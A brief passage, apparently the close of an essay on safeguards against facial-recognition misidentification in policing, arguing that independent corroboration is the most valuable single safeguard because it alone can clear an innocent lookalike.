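A police force that could adopt only one of these safeguards should probably choose independent corroboration, even though it ranks third. It is the only one that can clear an innocent lookalike after the software, two examiners and an eyewitness have all identified him as the man in the picture.
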